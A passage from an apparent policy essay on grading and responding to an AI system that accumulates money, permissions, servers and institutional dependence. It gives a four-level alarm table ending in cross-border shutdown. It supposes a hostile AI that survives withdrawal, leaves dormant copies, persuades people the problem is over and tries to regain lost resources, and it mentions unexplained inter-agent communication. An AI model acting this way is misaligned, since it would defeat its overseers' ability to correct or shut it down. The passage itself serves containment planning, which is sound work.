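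The four measures cannot establish which kind of case it is, because a large holding looks the same whatever the motive. Early responses should therefore be suitable for both. The following levels are a synthesis for grading holdings, and are not part of either framework:

| Alarm | Trigger | Response | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One measure passes its limit | Check the figure against a second source and run a revocation drill | The customer or company operating the system |
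| Hold | Two measures with unrelated errors pass their limits, or a drill takes too long | Freeze budgets, permissions and new uses at their present size | The operator and the developer, with the regulator informed |
| Restrict | A holding survives withdrawal through a trusted channel | Freeze funds, end server rentals and move critical functions to substitutes | Banks, token issuers, cloud providers, developers and regulators |
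| Contain | Holdings keep growing despite these restrictions | Shut the model down across companies and, if necessary, isolate networks | Governments, acting together where the system crosses borders |

Circuit-breakers are best suited to the first two levels. A bank's software could stop an agent's payments within seconds of the agent passing a limit, long before anyone read the alert. But if a single sign triggered them, circuit-breakers would stop about 105 harmless deployments for each real case. They should therefore pause payments or block new permissions, which an operator can undo in a minute, and never delete anything.

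At the third level, dependence needs different treatment from money. Freezing a wallet harms few people, whereas cutting hospitals off from the model that runs their admissions could harm patients. Hospitals should start a substitute before the model is withdrawn, which is possible only if they have prepared one. Gruetzemacher argues more generally that resilience matters because officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. Shortening the time needed to replace a model therefore reduces dependence on it and makes it more realistic to act against the other parts of its power base.

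Many of the powers needed for the third level already exist, but they belong to separate companies. A token issuer can freeze an address, a cloud provider can close an account and a developer can revoke access, but nobody is clearly responsible for asking them all to act at the same time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes loss-of-control risks as increasingly plausible and still unaddressed, and calls for comprehensive emergency protocols. The fourth level would need even more preparation. Gruetzemacher thinks that escalation against a hostile system requires the kind of authorisation that governments use for national security. That authorisation is better drafted before an incident.

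The company that profits from a model should not set the alarm level, since it has an obvious interest in concluding that an alarm is false. The response to an alarm should also be fixed beforehand. For example, a rule could require that unexplained communication between agents pauses a test until someone outside the team approves a restart. Under such a rule, the team on duty could not have decided for itself whether to continue after OpenAI's alert in June.

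There should also be a rule for lowering an alarm. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat, and warns that lifting containment too early puts everyone back where they started. A hostile system might leave inactive copies on other machines, or persuade someone that the problem is over. Before lifting restrictions, the people in charge should repeat the measurements with different sources and run another drill. They should also wait longer than the longest gap between the system's past attempts to regain what it lost.
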